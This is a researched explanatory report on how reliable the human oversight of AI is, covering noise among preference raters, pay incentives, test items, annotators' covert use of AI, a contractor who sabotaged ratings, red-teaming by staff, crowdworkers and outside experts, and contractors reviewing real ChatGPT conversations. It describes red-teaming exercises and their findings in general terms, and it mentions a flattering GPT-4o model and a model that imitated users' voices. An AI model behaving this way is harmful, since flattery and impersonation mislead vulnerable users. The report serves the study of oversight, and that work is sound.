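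Having annotators use different AI tools would probably not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

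Agreement scores, which already miss shared mistakes, would make copying look like success, because annotators who use the same tool agree almost perfectly.

### What random mistakes cost

Random mistakes are less dangerous, but they still make raters' preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 70 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but a quarter of all clicks land on the wrong button. A then gets three-quarters of the 70 percent and a quarter of the other 30 percent, or 60 percent in total. Its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 10.

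If a share *e* of the labels is flipped at random, the lead shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same result for a common method of training models directly on people's preferences. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many ratings to see the smaller lead as clearly. That is 1.6 times as many if 10 percent of the labels are flipped, 4 times at 25 percent, and 25 times at 40 percent.

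If raters paid attention to only half of their tasks and clicked at random on the rest, a quarter of their labels would be flipped, since random clicks are right half the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite several studies that found noise above 20 percent in preference data. Some of this noise is probably honest disagreement. At 20 percent noise, a developer would need 2.8 times as much data as with noise-free labels.

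Developers can also correct for randomly flipped preference labels during training. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes one way to do this, but its theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, which in practice has to be estimated by trying several values. Neither this correction nor extra data helps when raters share a mistake.

### Paying for speed when nobody can see care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation for why raters might be careless that requires neither dishonesty nor incompetence. Their model concerns a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. They applied it to schoolteachers, builders and salespeople, but it also fits rating work well if the employer measures speed but not care.

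The worker in the model decides how much effort to put into speed and how much into care. Only the total effort tires the worker, so the two compete. People don't mind a certain amount of work, and will do that much for a flat wage. Beyond that point they need extra pay. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output:

Pay = *β* + *α* × measured output

Suppose a rater is content to make ten units of effort a day, and the value of the day's work is the effort spent on speed multiplied by the effort spent on care. On a flat wage, where *α* is zero, the rater gains nothing by favoring either and so is willing to divide the effort as the developer asks. An even split gives a value of 5 × 5, or 25. If the developer then adds a small bonus for each finished task, only effort spent on speed raises the rater's pay, so the rater puts all their effort into speed. Even if the bonus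 leads the rater to work harder, at 12 units, the value of the work falls to 12 × 0, or zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that flat pay is best in this case, even for a worker who doesn't mind an unpredictable income. Their proof assumes that work done without care is worthless, which is too strong for most rating work, because a careless rater who is right 60 percent of the time still provides some information.

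A milder version of the model allows for this. Suppose each extra unit of effort on speed takes half a unit away from care, and a unit of speed is worth $10 to the developer while a unit of care is worth $16. Each extra unit of speed then gains the developer $10 and loses $8 worth of care, so a bonus of up to $2 per unit is worthwhile, or less if the worker dislikes risk. If a unit of care is worth more than $20, the developer would do better to discourage speed. If practice at working fast also makes it easier to be careful, the best bonus is larger than it would be for speed alone.

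### Piece rates, wages and the vendor in between

The model predicts that raters paid by the piece will rush unless someone checks their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that piece rates were fairly rare in manufacturing and often came with careful inspection. Raters on an hourly wage have less reason to rush, unless a strict timer makes keeping the job depend on speed. The model therefore applies to salaried raters at a vendor like GlobalLogic as well as to crowdworkers.

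Its prediction about employment is less direct. In the model, an independent contractor owns the business's assets and keeps any gain or loss in their value, as the owner of a franchised restaurant does. The contractor therefore has a reason to look after the assets, so strong sales incentives are safe. An employee looks after someone else's assets and should get a flat wage. Employment is the better arrangement when output is hard to measure or the value of the assets is unpredictable.

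Crowdworkers are rewarded for output, as contractors are, but they lack a contractor's reason to care about the result because the main asset at stake, the AI model and its reputation, belongs to the developer. In the economic model, this combination produces no care at all. Crowdworkers do own their approval ratings, but the value of those ratings depends on passing the platform's checks, whether or not the checks measure care.

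The model also applies when an annotation company employs the workers, since it too can pay flat wages. This may help explain why company annotators made far fewer errors than the crowd in the study by Rädsch and colleagues. However, the company itself is in the position of the worker if the developer pays it for each label or can replace it with a faster competitor. Its managers then have a reason to rush annotators even if they pay them a flat wage.

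The closest evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from firms that sold electronic components. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales force rather than outside representatives in a district was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This supports the model's explanation of why firms hire employees, but doesn't show that the employees did better work.

The model also implies that an employer should assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could pay by the piece for transcribing speech, where errors are easy to find, and pay a flat wage for judging whether a chatbot's advice was kind. If one person does both jobs on a bonus, the transcription will take time away from the judging.

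The model accounts for conscience only as part of the work that people are content to do for a flat wage. Some raters take more care than it predicts, even when doing so costs them money. But the prediction depends mainly on whether developers can see how careful raters are, and developers have several ways to check.

### Test items and the worker who just passes

If test items, also called golden questions, accurately measure how carefully a rater works, the developer can reward high scores and the problem largely disappears. Holmstrom and Milgrom made a similar point about construction contracts. Commercial contracts often reward finishing on time because the buyers can specify and inspect quality, but home remodeling contracts rarely do.

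*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines how annotators respond to being tested. In its model, a company pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the annotator passes. An annotator who expects to pass comfortably can save effort by being slightly less careful. Adding test items measures care more precisely, but also makes it safer for annotators to aim just above the pass mark. The company can raise the mark, but some careful annotators will then miss the bonus through bad luck.

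Extra test items are less useful than they seem because annotators adjust their effort. If their effort stayed the same, the chance of failing a good annotator would fall exponentially with *n*, the number of test items. When annotators adjust, the company's loss from being unable to see their effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 test items to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half.

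Liu and colleagues concluded that test items should have clear answers and look like the other tasks. They tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some test items were real comparisons between two answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every test item right were more accurate on the remaining tasks than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger when the test items were real comparisons, since obvious tests mostly show whether someone is looking out for tests.

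The researchers identified clear comparisons by selecting those a reward model was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they examined, people's choices matched the reward model's on over 90 percent of these comparisons. The method is inexpensive and would catch annotators who click at random. It would miss those who copy answers from an AI tool, because questions on which one AI model agrees with people are questions a similar tool will answer correctly.

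Test items also need clear answers, which limits what they can measure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* points out that nobody would need annotators if the right answer were available for every item. A rater can pass every test on easy comparisons and still do badly on the hard ones, where the developer most needs help.

### Second reviews and repeated questions

A second review is a weak check on hard cases because careful people can prefer different answers. Suppose that 70 percent of careful people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. A careful rater and a careful expert will both choose A 49 percent of the time and both choose B 9 percent of the time, so they agree on 58 percent of such comparisons. A rater who clicks at random on a fifth of tasks and is careful on the others agrees with the expert 56.4 percent of the time.

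An expert would need to review about 6,000 comparisons to catch the careless rater four times in five while wrongly accusing the careful one no more than one time in 20. About 100 reviews would be enough if 95 percent of careful people would choose the same answer. Second reviews therefore work much better for clear mistakes than for close calls.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the fewest reviews that any method would need to reduce errors to a reasonable level, even if it used the exact share of people who would prefer each answer. On three of four preference datasets, the minimum was 100 to 500 reviews per annotator. In their example, an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of those could instead hire the experts to do the rating, but it would then need a way to check the experts' work.

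Developers also can't tell from a finished model's poor performance which raters were careless, because they pool each annotator's ratings with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data.

Liu and colleagues prefer to check annotators by repeating comparisons and seeing whether their answers match. They assume that random clicks match half the time and that even a fully careful person sometimes changes their mind. If a careful rater's answers match 95 percent of the time, those of a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of tasks would match 86 percent of the time. About 50 repeated comparisons would be enough to tell the two apart, without involving an expert.

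A repeated question tests only whether a rater is consistent. The table compares how well the four common checks should detect different kinds of poor work.

| Check | Random clicking | Copying an AI tool | Choosing the worse answer on purpose | A mistake most raters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | Yes, on clear questions | No, and copying can raise the score | Yes, if few people do it | No |
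| Test items | Yes | No, if the tool knows the answers | Yes, if the rater can't spot them | Only if the developer has noticed the mistake |
| Expert review | Yes, but slowly on close calls | Only if the style gives it away | Yes, on clear questions | Only if the expert doesn't share it |
| Repeated questions | Yes | No, if the tool repeats itself | No, if the rater is consistent | No |

Random clicking is the only kind of poor work that all four checks can detect. It is also the kind that developers can most easily overcome by buying more data.

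### Annotators who use AI in secret

Copying answers from an AI tool is rational when a system rewards speed and checks only that answers are plausible. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes two experiments, run in the early days of ChatGPT, that measured how often crowdworkers did this. In the first, 161 workers on Prolific summarized scientific abstracts without being told whether they could use AI. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT and on AI-generated ones, then used it to estimate that about a third of the new summaries came from a language model.

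This estimate depends on the classifier, but the workers' behavior supports it. The classifier had no information about whether workers had copied and pasted text, yet it marked 55 percent of the summaries as AI-generated when they had and only 9 percent when they had not.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task that combined different requests and obstacles. With no restrictions, estimated AI use was 27.6 percent. It fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. A vaguer request to summarize "in your own words" made no significant difference. Showing the abstract as an image would probably be less effective now, since common AI tools can read images.

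The summaries marked as AI-generated kept 40 percent of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for the others. A reviewer grading for quality might well have preferred them. However, they were much more alike. A developer would lose the variety it was paying for, and checking answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the loss. Asking workers directly not to use AI had a drawback too, as it slightly reduced the share of keywords they kept.

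Asking workers afterward whether they had used AI was not very reliable. Of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Later surveys may therefore underestimate AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites one such survey, in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

More recent evidence points the other way. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study of survey responses from 13 companies. Fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that a human probably did not write. For the other company, Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16 percent of 400 responses. Prolific funded the study, employs its lead author and built the detector it used. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that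 chatbots could complete such surveys, objected that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the detector.

The study also recruited people with high approval ratings and gave them a survey, which is less tedious than summarizing abstracts, so the low figure may be right for surveys but too low for data work. The flagged responses were poor, so the researchers suspected that they came from old-fashioned automated scripts. When the researchers ran three chatbots on the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures of quality. A developer that tries to detect AI use by looking for bad answers will miss AI responses that are good.

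### Contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects

Covert AI use also occurs outside low-paid crowdwork. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, draws on interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models through outside companies. Some of the projects involve reading real ChatGPT conversations and judging whether the replies are too flattering or sound too human. According to an internal document, the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

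One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that companies constantly let them go for it. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The second contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The dismissals show that this enforcement catches some people, but not how many it misses.

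The instructions that Cox obtained suggest that detecting AI-written work is difficult. Reviewers are told not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead. Contractors said that reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A contractor who edits the AI's answer and waits a few minutes before submitting it would avoid most of these signs, and reviewers might wrongly suspect someone who writes quickly and often uses dashes.

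Reviewers also aren't allowed to tell contractors why they suspect them, since this would help cheats avoid detection. The policy makes sense against cheats, but it denies honest contractors the chance to explain, and contractors don't learn from a review how to do the work better. Reviewers can't use AI, even to check their grammar, but Cox doesn't report how anyone verifies that.

Banning contractors from using AI keeps their judgment independent only if they don't see AI output some other way. In a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people an AI model's suggested labels moved their own labels strongly toward the model's. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. When the researchers used these labels to test AI models, the models' scores rose sharply, for some labels by as much as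 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose because the test labels now partly copied an AI model's suggestions, not because the models had improved.

Developers can keep an AI's answer from influencing raters by hiding it until they have chosen. That would not work for a project designed to have people approve AI-written labels, or for a vendor like GlobalLogic, whose managers told raters to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects.

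### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage them. This person sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work and doubted that the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating.

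The arithmetic partly supports that doubt. If one rater in a hundred always chooses the worse answer, the group's signal shrinks by 2 percent. A rater who clicked at random would shrink it by only 1 percent, because random clicks add nothing, while a saboteur also cancels a careful colleague's vote. But many tasks have only a few raters, so one saboteur has a larger effect. If three people judge each answer and one is a saboteur, the other two must both be right for the majority to be right. At 80 percent accuracy each, that happens 64 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for three honest raters.

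Test items would easily catch a saboteur who always chose the worse answer, but one who did it occasionally, or only on close calls, would look like a rater with unusual taste. This single anonymous account shows that deliberate bad rating happens, but not how common it is. It also gives no reason to think that a secure job would have prevented the sabotage, since the contractor objected to the technology.

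### Spam in Scale AI's projects for Google

The best-documented failure of quality assurance at a vendor happened at Scale AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation into "Bulba Experts", a Scale project to train Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the project with people with relevant expertise, but according to internal documents covering the 11 months from March 2023, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT.

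Former workers gave several explanations. One who had managed a queue of contributors said clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The same person said Scale's allocation team once added 800 spammers to the project, and there weren't enough staff to track them down. Many still got paid, and some who had been caught came back by disguising their location. To counter spam, Scale blocked contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Egypt, and checked submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector of the kind that reviewers on OpenAI projects may no longer use.

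A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before any work reached customers. The documents show that Scale was looking for spam, but neither they nor Scale's reply establishes how much of it reached Google, which is the figure that matters for oversight.

Even a vendor that verifies degrees may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. These companies pay local rates, so people in poorer countries have a reason to buy a European account. The buyer may be competent, but the developer's records will describe someone else. A dataset meant to represent German opinion could then contain few responses from Germans.

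### Removing bad work costs money and catches honest people

Developers who detect poor work often still have to pay for it. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, and had to discard the answers of 23 of them. That raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, well above the $68.75 that the researchers paid local students.

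Vendors can also ban workers by mistake. In 2025, Business Insider found Scale spreadsheets that rated thousands of contractors with labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", in documents that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that other files named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Scale said it was investigating the exposure of the documents. A worker who is mistakenly banned loses income, and the developer may lose a good rater.

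A developer's last resort is to change vendors. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), an article by a critic of the industry, cites a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's data below the promised standard and turned to Mercor and Surge. If the report is right, it partly supports the management view, because a buyer noticed poor work and acted on it. But Meta already owned nearly half of Scale by then, and a year later Mercor was removing contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI.

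## Red-teaming by employees, contractors and independent outsiders

A developer can test raters with questions whose answers it already knows, but it can't check red-teamers as easily because it wants them to find faults it doesn't know about. If a red team reports nothing serious, the model may be safe, or the testers may have lacked skill or stopped looking.

Adding people to a red team helps because only one member needs to find a fault, whereas adding raters helps because a majority can outvote one who makes a mistake. Suppose each of 20 generalists independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular fault in a model's chemistry answers. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 64 percent. For two chemists with a 50 percent chance each, it is 75 percent. Hiring even 300 generalists won't help if it would never occur to any of them to ask about chemistry.

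### Four groups of red-teamers

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues compare red-teamers inside and outside AI companies. All four work at Microsoft Research, but their essay uses no internal Microsoft information and reports no new data.

Gillespie and colleagues describe a developer's own staff as having secure jobs and a good understanding of how models work. But staff may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and many have no training in the languages, law or history that would help them recognize some harms. Developers also contract crowdworkers, who are paid per task to attack a model, and subject experts, who bring knowledge that the staff lack. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, although most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on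 online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues say companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money.

The fourth group consists of outsiders whom the developer neither selects nor pays, such as academics, hobbyists and ordinary users. More than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, tested leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Such events can involve a wider range of people than a company's red team, but they depend on the companies to give testers access and to act on the results.

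The table describes typical conditions, which vary from project to project.

| | Developer's staff | Contracted crowdworkers | Contracted experts | Unselected, unpaid outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Earliest and deepest | Usually a chat window | Whatever the developer grants, often before release | The public product, unless the developer agrees to more |
| Time | Paid, but limited by the release schedule | Minutes per attempt | A fixed project | As much as they can spare |
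| Knowledge of the system | High | Low | A briefing, plus their own subject | Mostly public information |
| Freedom to publish | Low | Low | Limited by confidentiality terms | Highest |
| Reason to please the developer | Career and colleagues | Approval of their tasks | Future work and early access | Weakest, unless they need continued access |

Some testers don't fit neatly into one group. In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who find faults, but may not choose them in advance. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for its budget, but may need the developer's permission to test a model before release.

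### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

No published study seems to have given the same model to all four groups for the same length of time. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) offers a partial comparison between crowdworkers and a developer's staff. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The workers chose their own topics and didn't know which of several models they were attacking. Together they made 38,961 attempts.

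About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of those attempts, more than 600 each, while the rest made fewer than 30 each. The workers also differed in skill. After adjusting for differences between the models, the researchers found that some workers were particularly effective at getting harmful answers and others were not. A developer that hires 300 crowdworkers may therefore be relying mostly on a few dozen of them, and any blind spots those few share will leave gaps in the testing.

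The crowdworkers' data had some obvious gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code from the models, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. This is direct evidence that employees can find faults that crowdworkers miss, but the paper gives no counts, and the employees knew the models far better. The crowdworkers also surprised the researchers with a small group of attempts about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways.

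Pay may have affected what the workers tried. Those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some kept reusing one template, which a piece rate would encourage. Others asked for dangerous technical information. The researchers didn't know whether these workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

People also struggled to agree on what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attempts and rated how well the attacker had done. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to a yes or no. If people disagree this much about single conversations, a claim that one group of testers found more faults than another will depend heavily on who rates the attempts.

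The researchers couldn't test whether a more varied group of workers would have found more kinds of fault. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, and because the researchers had collected the data anonymously, they couldn't link workers' backgrounds to the faults those workers found.

### What OpenAI's outside testers found

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain why the company has used outside testers since 2022 and give examples of the results. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of DALL-E, an image generator, found a gap in its defenses against sexual images, which OpenAI closed before release. Scientists helped assess how well the o1 models could write procedures for biology experiments.

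These examples show that outside testers found real faults, but not that employees would have missed them. OpenAI chose the examples, and Ahmad and colleagues don't say how many faults its staff found on their own. Noticing the imitated voice took no special training, so an employee with enough time might have heard it too. The biology example better supports hiring experts, because someone without laboratory experience could easily approve a procedure that wouldn't work or would be unsafe.

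OpenAI's staff usually decide first what to test, since they see early results and know what the model is supposed to do. Outside testers can then add to their list. Faults that testers find in an early version may disappear before release, but tests of the released product, which reflect what users get, come too late to protect the first users.

Afterward, OpenAI can turn the testers' examples into automated tests and run them on later models. One expert's discovery can therefore stay useful for years, which is a reason to pay for unusual knowledge even when it is expensive.

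Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge and effort as models improve. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an eight-stage public challenge that the company ran on an experimental safety system. Of the 339 people who passed the first stage, only four completed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. By contrast, the crowdworkers of 2022 could finish a conversation in about six minutes. An open challenge lets a developer find capable testers without having to identify them beforehand. Anthropic also offered bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for serious faults in its safeguards, which could make 50 hours of work worthwhile for a skilled outsider.

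### Inside and outside testing in 2026

Anthropic reported on its Transparency Hub in July 2026 that it uses both internal and external red-teaming. Its safeguards staff work with outside experts to test how well its models follow its usage policy. It has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's staff run their evaluations on the company's own infrastructure, while outside evaluators reach the models through an API. The outsiders can send many questions and study the answers, but they probably see much less than the staff do.

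With each new family of models, Anthropic publishes a system card that includes results from its safety evaluations and red-teaming. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report explaining whether it thinks the remaining risks are low enough to continue developing and deploying its models. Independent outsiders may review these reports, and their review is useful for catching conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. It differs from red-teaming, which can find evidence that the company didn't have.

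Anthropic describes its practice without saying who chooses or pays the reviewers, and without separating the faults that employees found from those that outsiders found. Publishing that breakdown would let others judge what outside testing adds, although some findings would be too dangerous to describe in detail.

### When outsiders are independent

Ahmad and colleagues say that external red-teaming increases trust in the results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". For this to be true of real conflicts, four conditions need to hold:

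1. The tester doesn't gain from a favorable result.
2. The tester can look where serious faults are likely to be.
3. The tester can report a fault without losing by it.
4. Someone other than the developer can learn the result or act on it.

Contracted experts often gain from keeping the developer happy. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers get early access to new models, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. They present this as a problem for the testers' competitors, but it also gives testers who value early access a reason to please the developer so that they are invited back. Crowdworkers face the opposite pressure on projects like Outlier's, which paid only for successful attempts.

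Developers also control much of what testers examine, because they choose the model version, the tools and the first list of topics. A company could do this in good faith and still direct every outsider to the areas its staff already worry about. Outsiders who use the public product can test whatever they like, but they can't examine a model that is still in development.

Even a well-paid tester can lose money by reporting a serious fault. Suppose a contractor expects $50,000 of future work from a developer, and a damaging report would raise the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. Submitting the report would then cost the contractor $10,000 on average, regardless of the fee for the current project.

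Even an honest red-team report may never be shared outside the developer. OpenAI's staff decide which findings violate its policies and whether a policy needs to change. Ahmad and colleagues treat public disclosure as the developer's choice, though they also say that red-teaming needs outside standards and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed.

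None of the four groups reliably meets all four conditions, because the people with the best access tend to depend most on the developer. A government institute could come closer if the developer can't withdraw the institute's access after a critical report.

How much this conflict of interest matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer that wants to fix a model benefits from hearing about its faults, so contractors may have little reason to hide them. The conflict is greater when a finding would delay a launch or appear in a public safety report. Contractors' testing can therefore help a developer find faults and still be poor evidence to everyone else that the model is safe.

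### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay the people who inspect them (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution three times a year and report to both the plant and the regulator.

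The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would usually cost, and some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

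The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. Half stayed in the old system, and the other half entered a new one with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
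- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

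The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28 percent cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. In 2015, Gujarat introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor regulators can influence the choice.

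The experiment is good evidence that an outside inspector's honesty can depend on who hires them. This weakens the claim that contractors are independent because they aren't employees. The experiment doesn't show that changing who chooses and pays them would be enough, since the four changes were made together. Duflo and colleagues also found nonexperimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy brought a further improvement.

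AI companies would find the repeated measurements hardest to copy. An agency can measure the same chimney again to check whether the auditor's number was about right. But if a second red team finds a fault that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest or the second may have been luckier. Random assignment is also easier when many auditors are qualified, and few people can judge a model's advice on virology.

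Industrial plants and AI developers also have different motives. A plant in Gujarat risked severe penalties if an auditor told the truth. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that almost 10 percent of plants had lost their water or electricity for a time in the year before the evaluation. An AI developer has more reason to want honest testing, because a hidden fault can harm its customers and its reputation. But the penalties also gave plants a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. Honest red-team reports might change less if nobody could make a developer respond to them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

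### Psychological strain

Red-teamers have to imagine how someone might cause harm and then get a model to help. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be more distressing than reading harmful material, because the tester takes part in creating it. Their paper contains no new data, but it draws on research into actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. In one study they cite, people gave electric shocks to a virtual character and showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew she wasn't real.

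There is less evidence about red-teamers themselves. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22, some of whom had also answered the survey. Only nine of the survey respondents did red-teaming, for a median of 15 hours a week. Some people in all three kinds of work described guilt, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. The researchers also found that people who were better at red-teaming could feel worse about themselves for what they had made the model produce.

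Anthropic's crowdworkers had a better experience in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues reported that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. A separate group, who reviewed the finished attempts, rated how "upset" they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, though only 15 people answered that survey. The crowdworkers could avoid topics that troubled them, and the reviewers could skip a conversation after seeing a preview. A red-teamer whose job is to test a model on child abuse every day has much less choice about the material.

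It isn't clear how often contractors lack psychological support. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey, including the full-time contractors who made up about a fifth of the group, said they had access to professional help. But one interviewee said well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Technology companies and their vendors helped recruit the participants, so the survey may have missed people with less support. Five of the nine red-teamers had used professional help, compared with 48 of all 67 respondents.

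Workers who have access to mental health care don't always feel able to use it. Gillespie and colleagues note that insecure jobs and demanding targets can keep workers from seeing a therapist. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which talking to colleagues was associated with less distress, while using mental health services was not. If the same is true of red-teamers, a contractor who works alone under a confidentiality agreement may lack the more useful kind of support.

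As of 2025, nobody seemed to have measured whether strain makes red-teamers miss faults. Pendse and colleagues suggest that better support could lead to more discoveries, because prolonged stress can reduce creativity, but they leave this to future research. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgment. A red-teamer preferred prepared questions because it was reassuring not to have invented them. That may protect the tester, but presumably it also makes new kinds of fault harder to find.

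Developers could test directly whether working only on disturbing topics affects how many faults red-teamers find. They could randomly assign some red-teamers to alternate between disturbing and harmless topics and others to stay on disturbing ones, then compare how many planted faults each group found in the same number of hours. Pendse and colleagues already recommend varying red-teamers' projects, as social workers' employers do to prevent exhaustion, so the experiment would mostly require counting the faults found.

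## Contractors who watch deployed systems, and whether their warnings are heard

Red-teamers mostly look for faults before users encounter them, while reviewers of a live system read conversations that have already happened. A fault these reviewers notice may already have hurt someone and may be hurting others. Their warnings do little good unless they quickly reach someone who can change the system.

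### Project Lily

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe a program in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They sometimes see a whole conversation rather than just one question. They rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies, partly to stop it from presenting itself as a person and to make it flatter users less. Several lawsuits claim that an overly flattering earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

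The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledged to Cox that some sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalization may see some.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked anything, and that the new elements were the program's size and its use of real chats. Real chats are valuable for oversight because paid writers and red-teamers can't invent everything users do. Removing personal details protects users, but it may also hide what makes an answer dangerous, such as the user's age or illness.

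A rating is a poor way to report an urgent problem. Suppose a contractor gives a very low score to a reply that encouraged a suicidal user. The score may make future models slightly less likely to write such replies, but it doesn't alert anyone that this user is in danger or that the current model may be giving other users similar replies.

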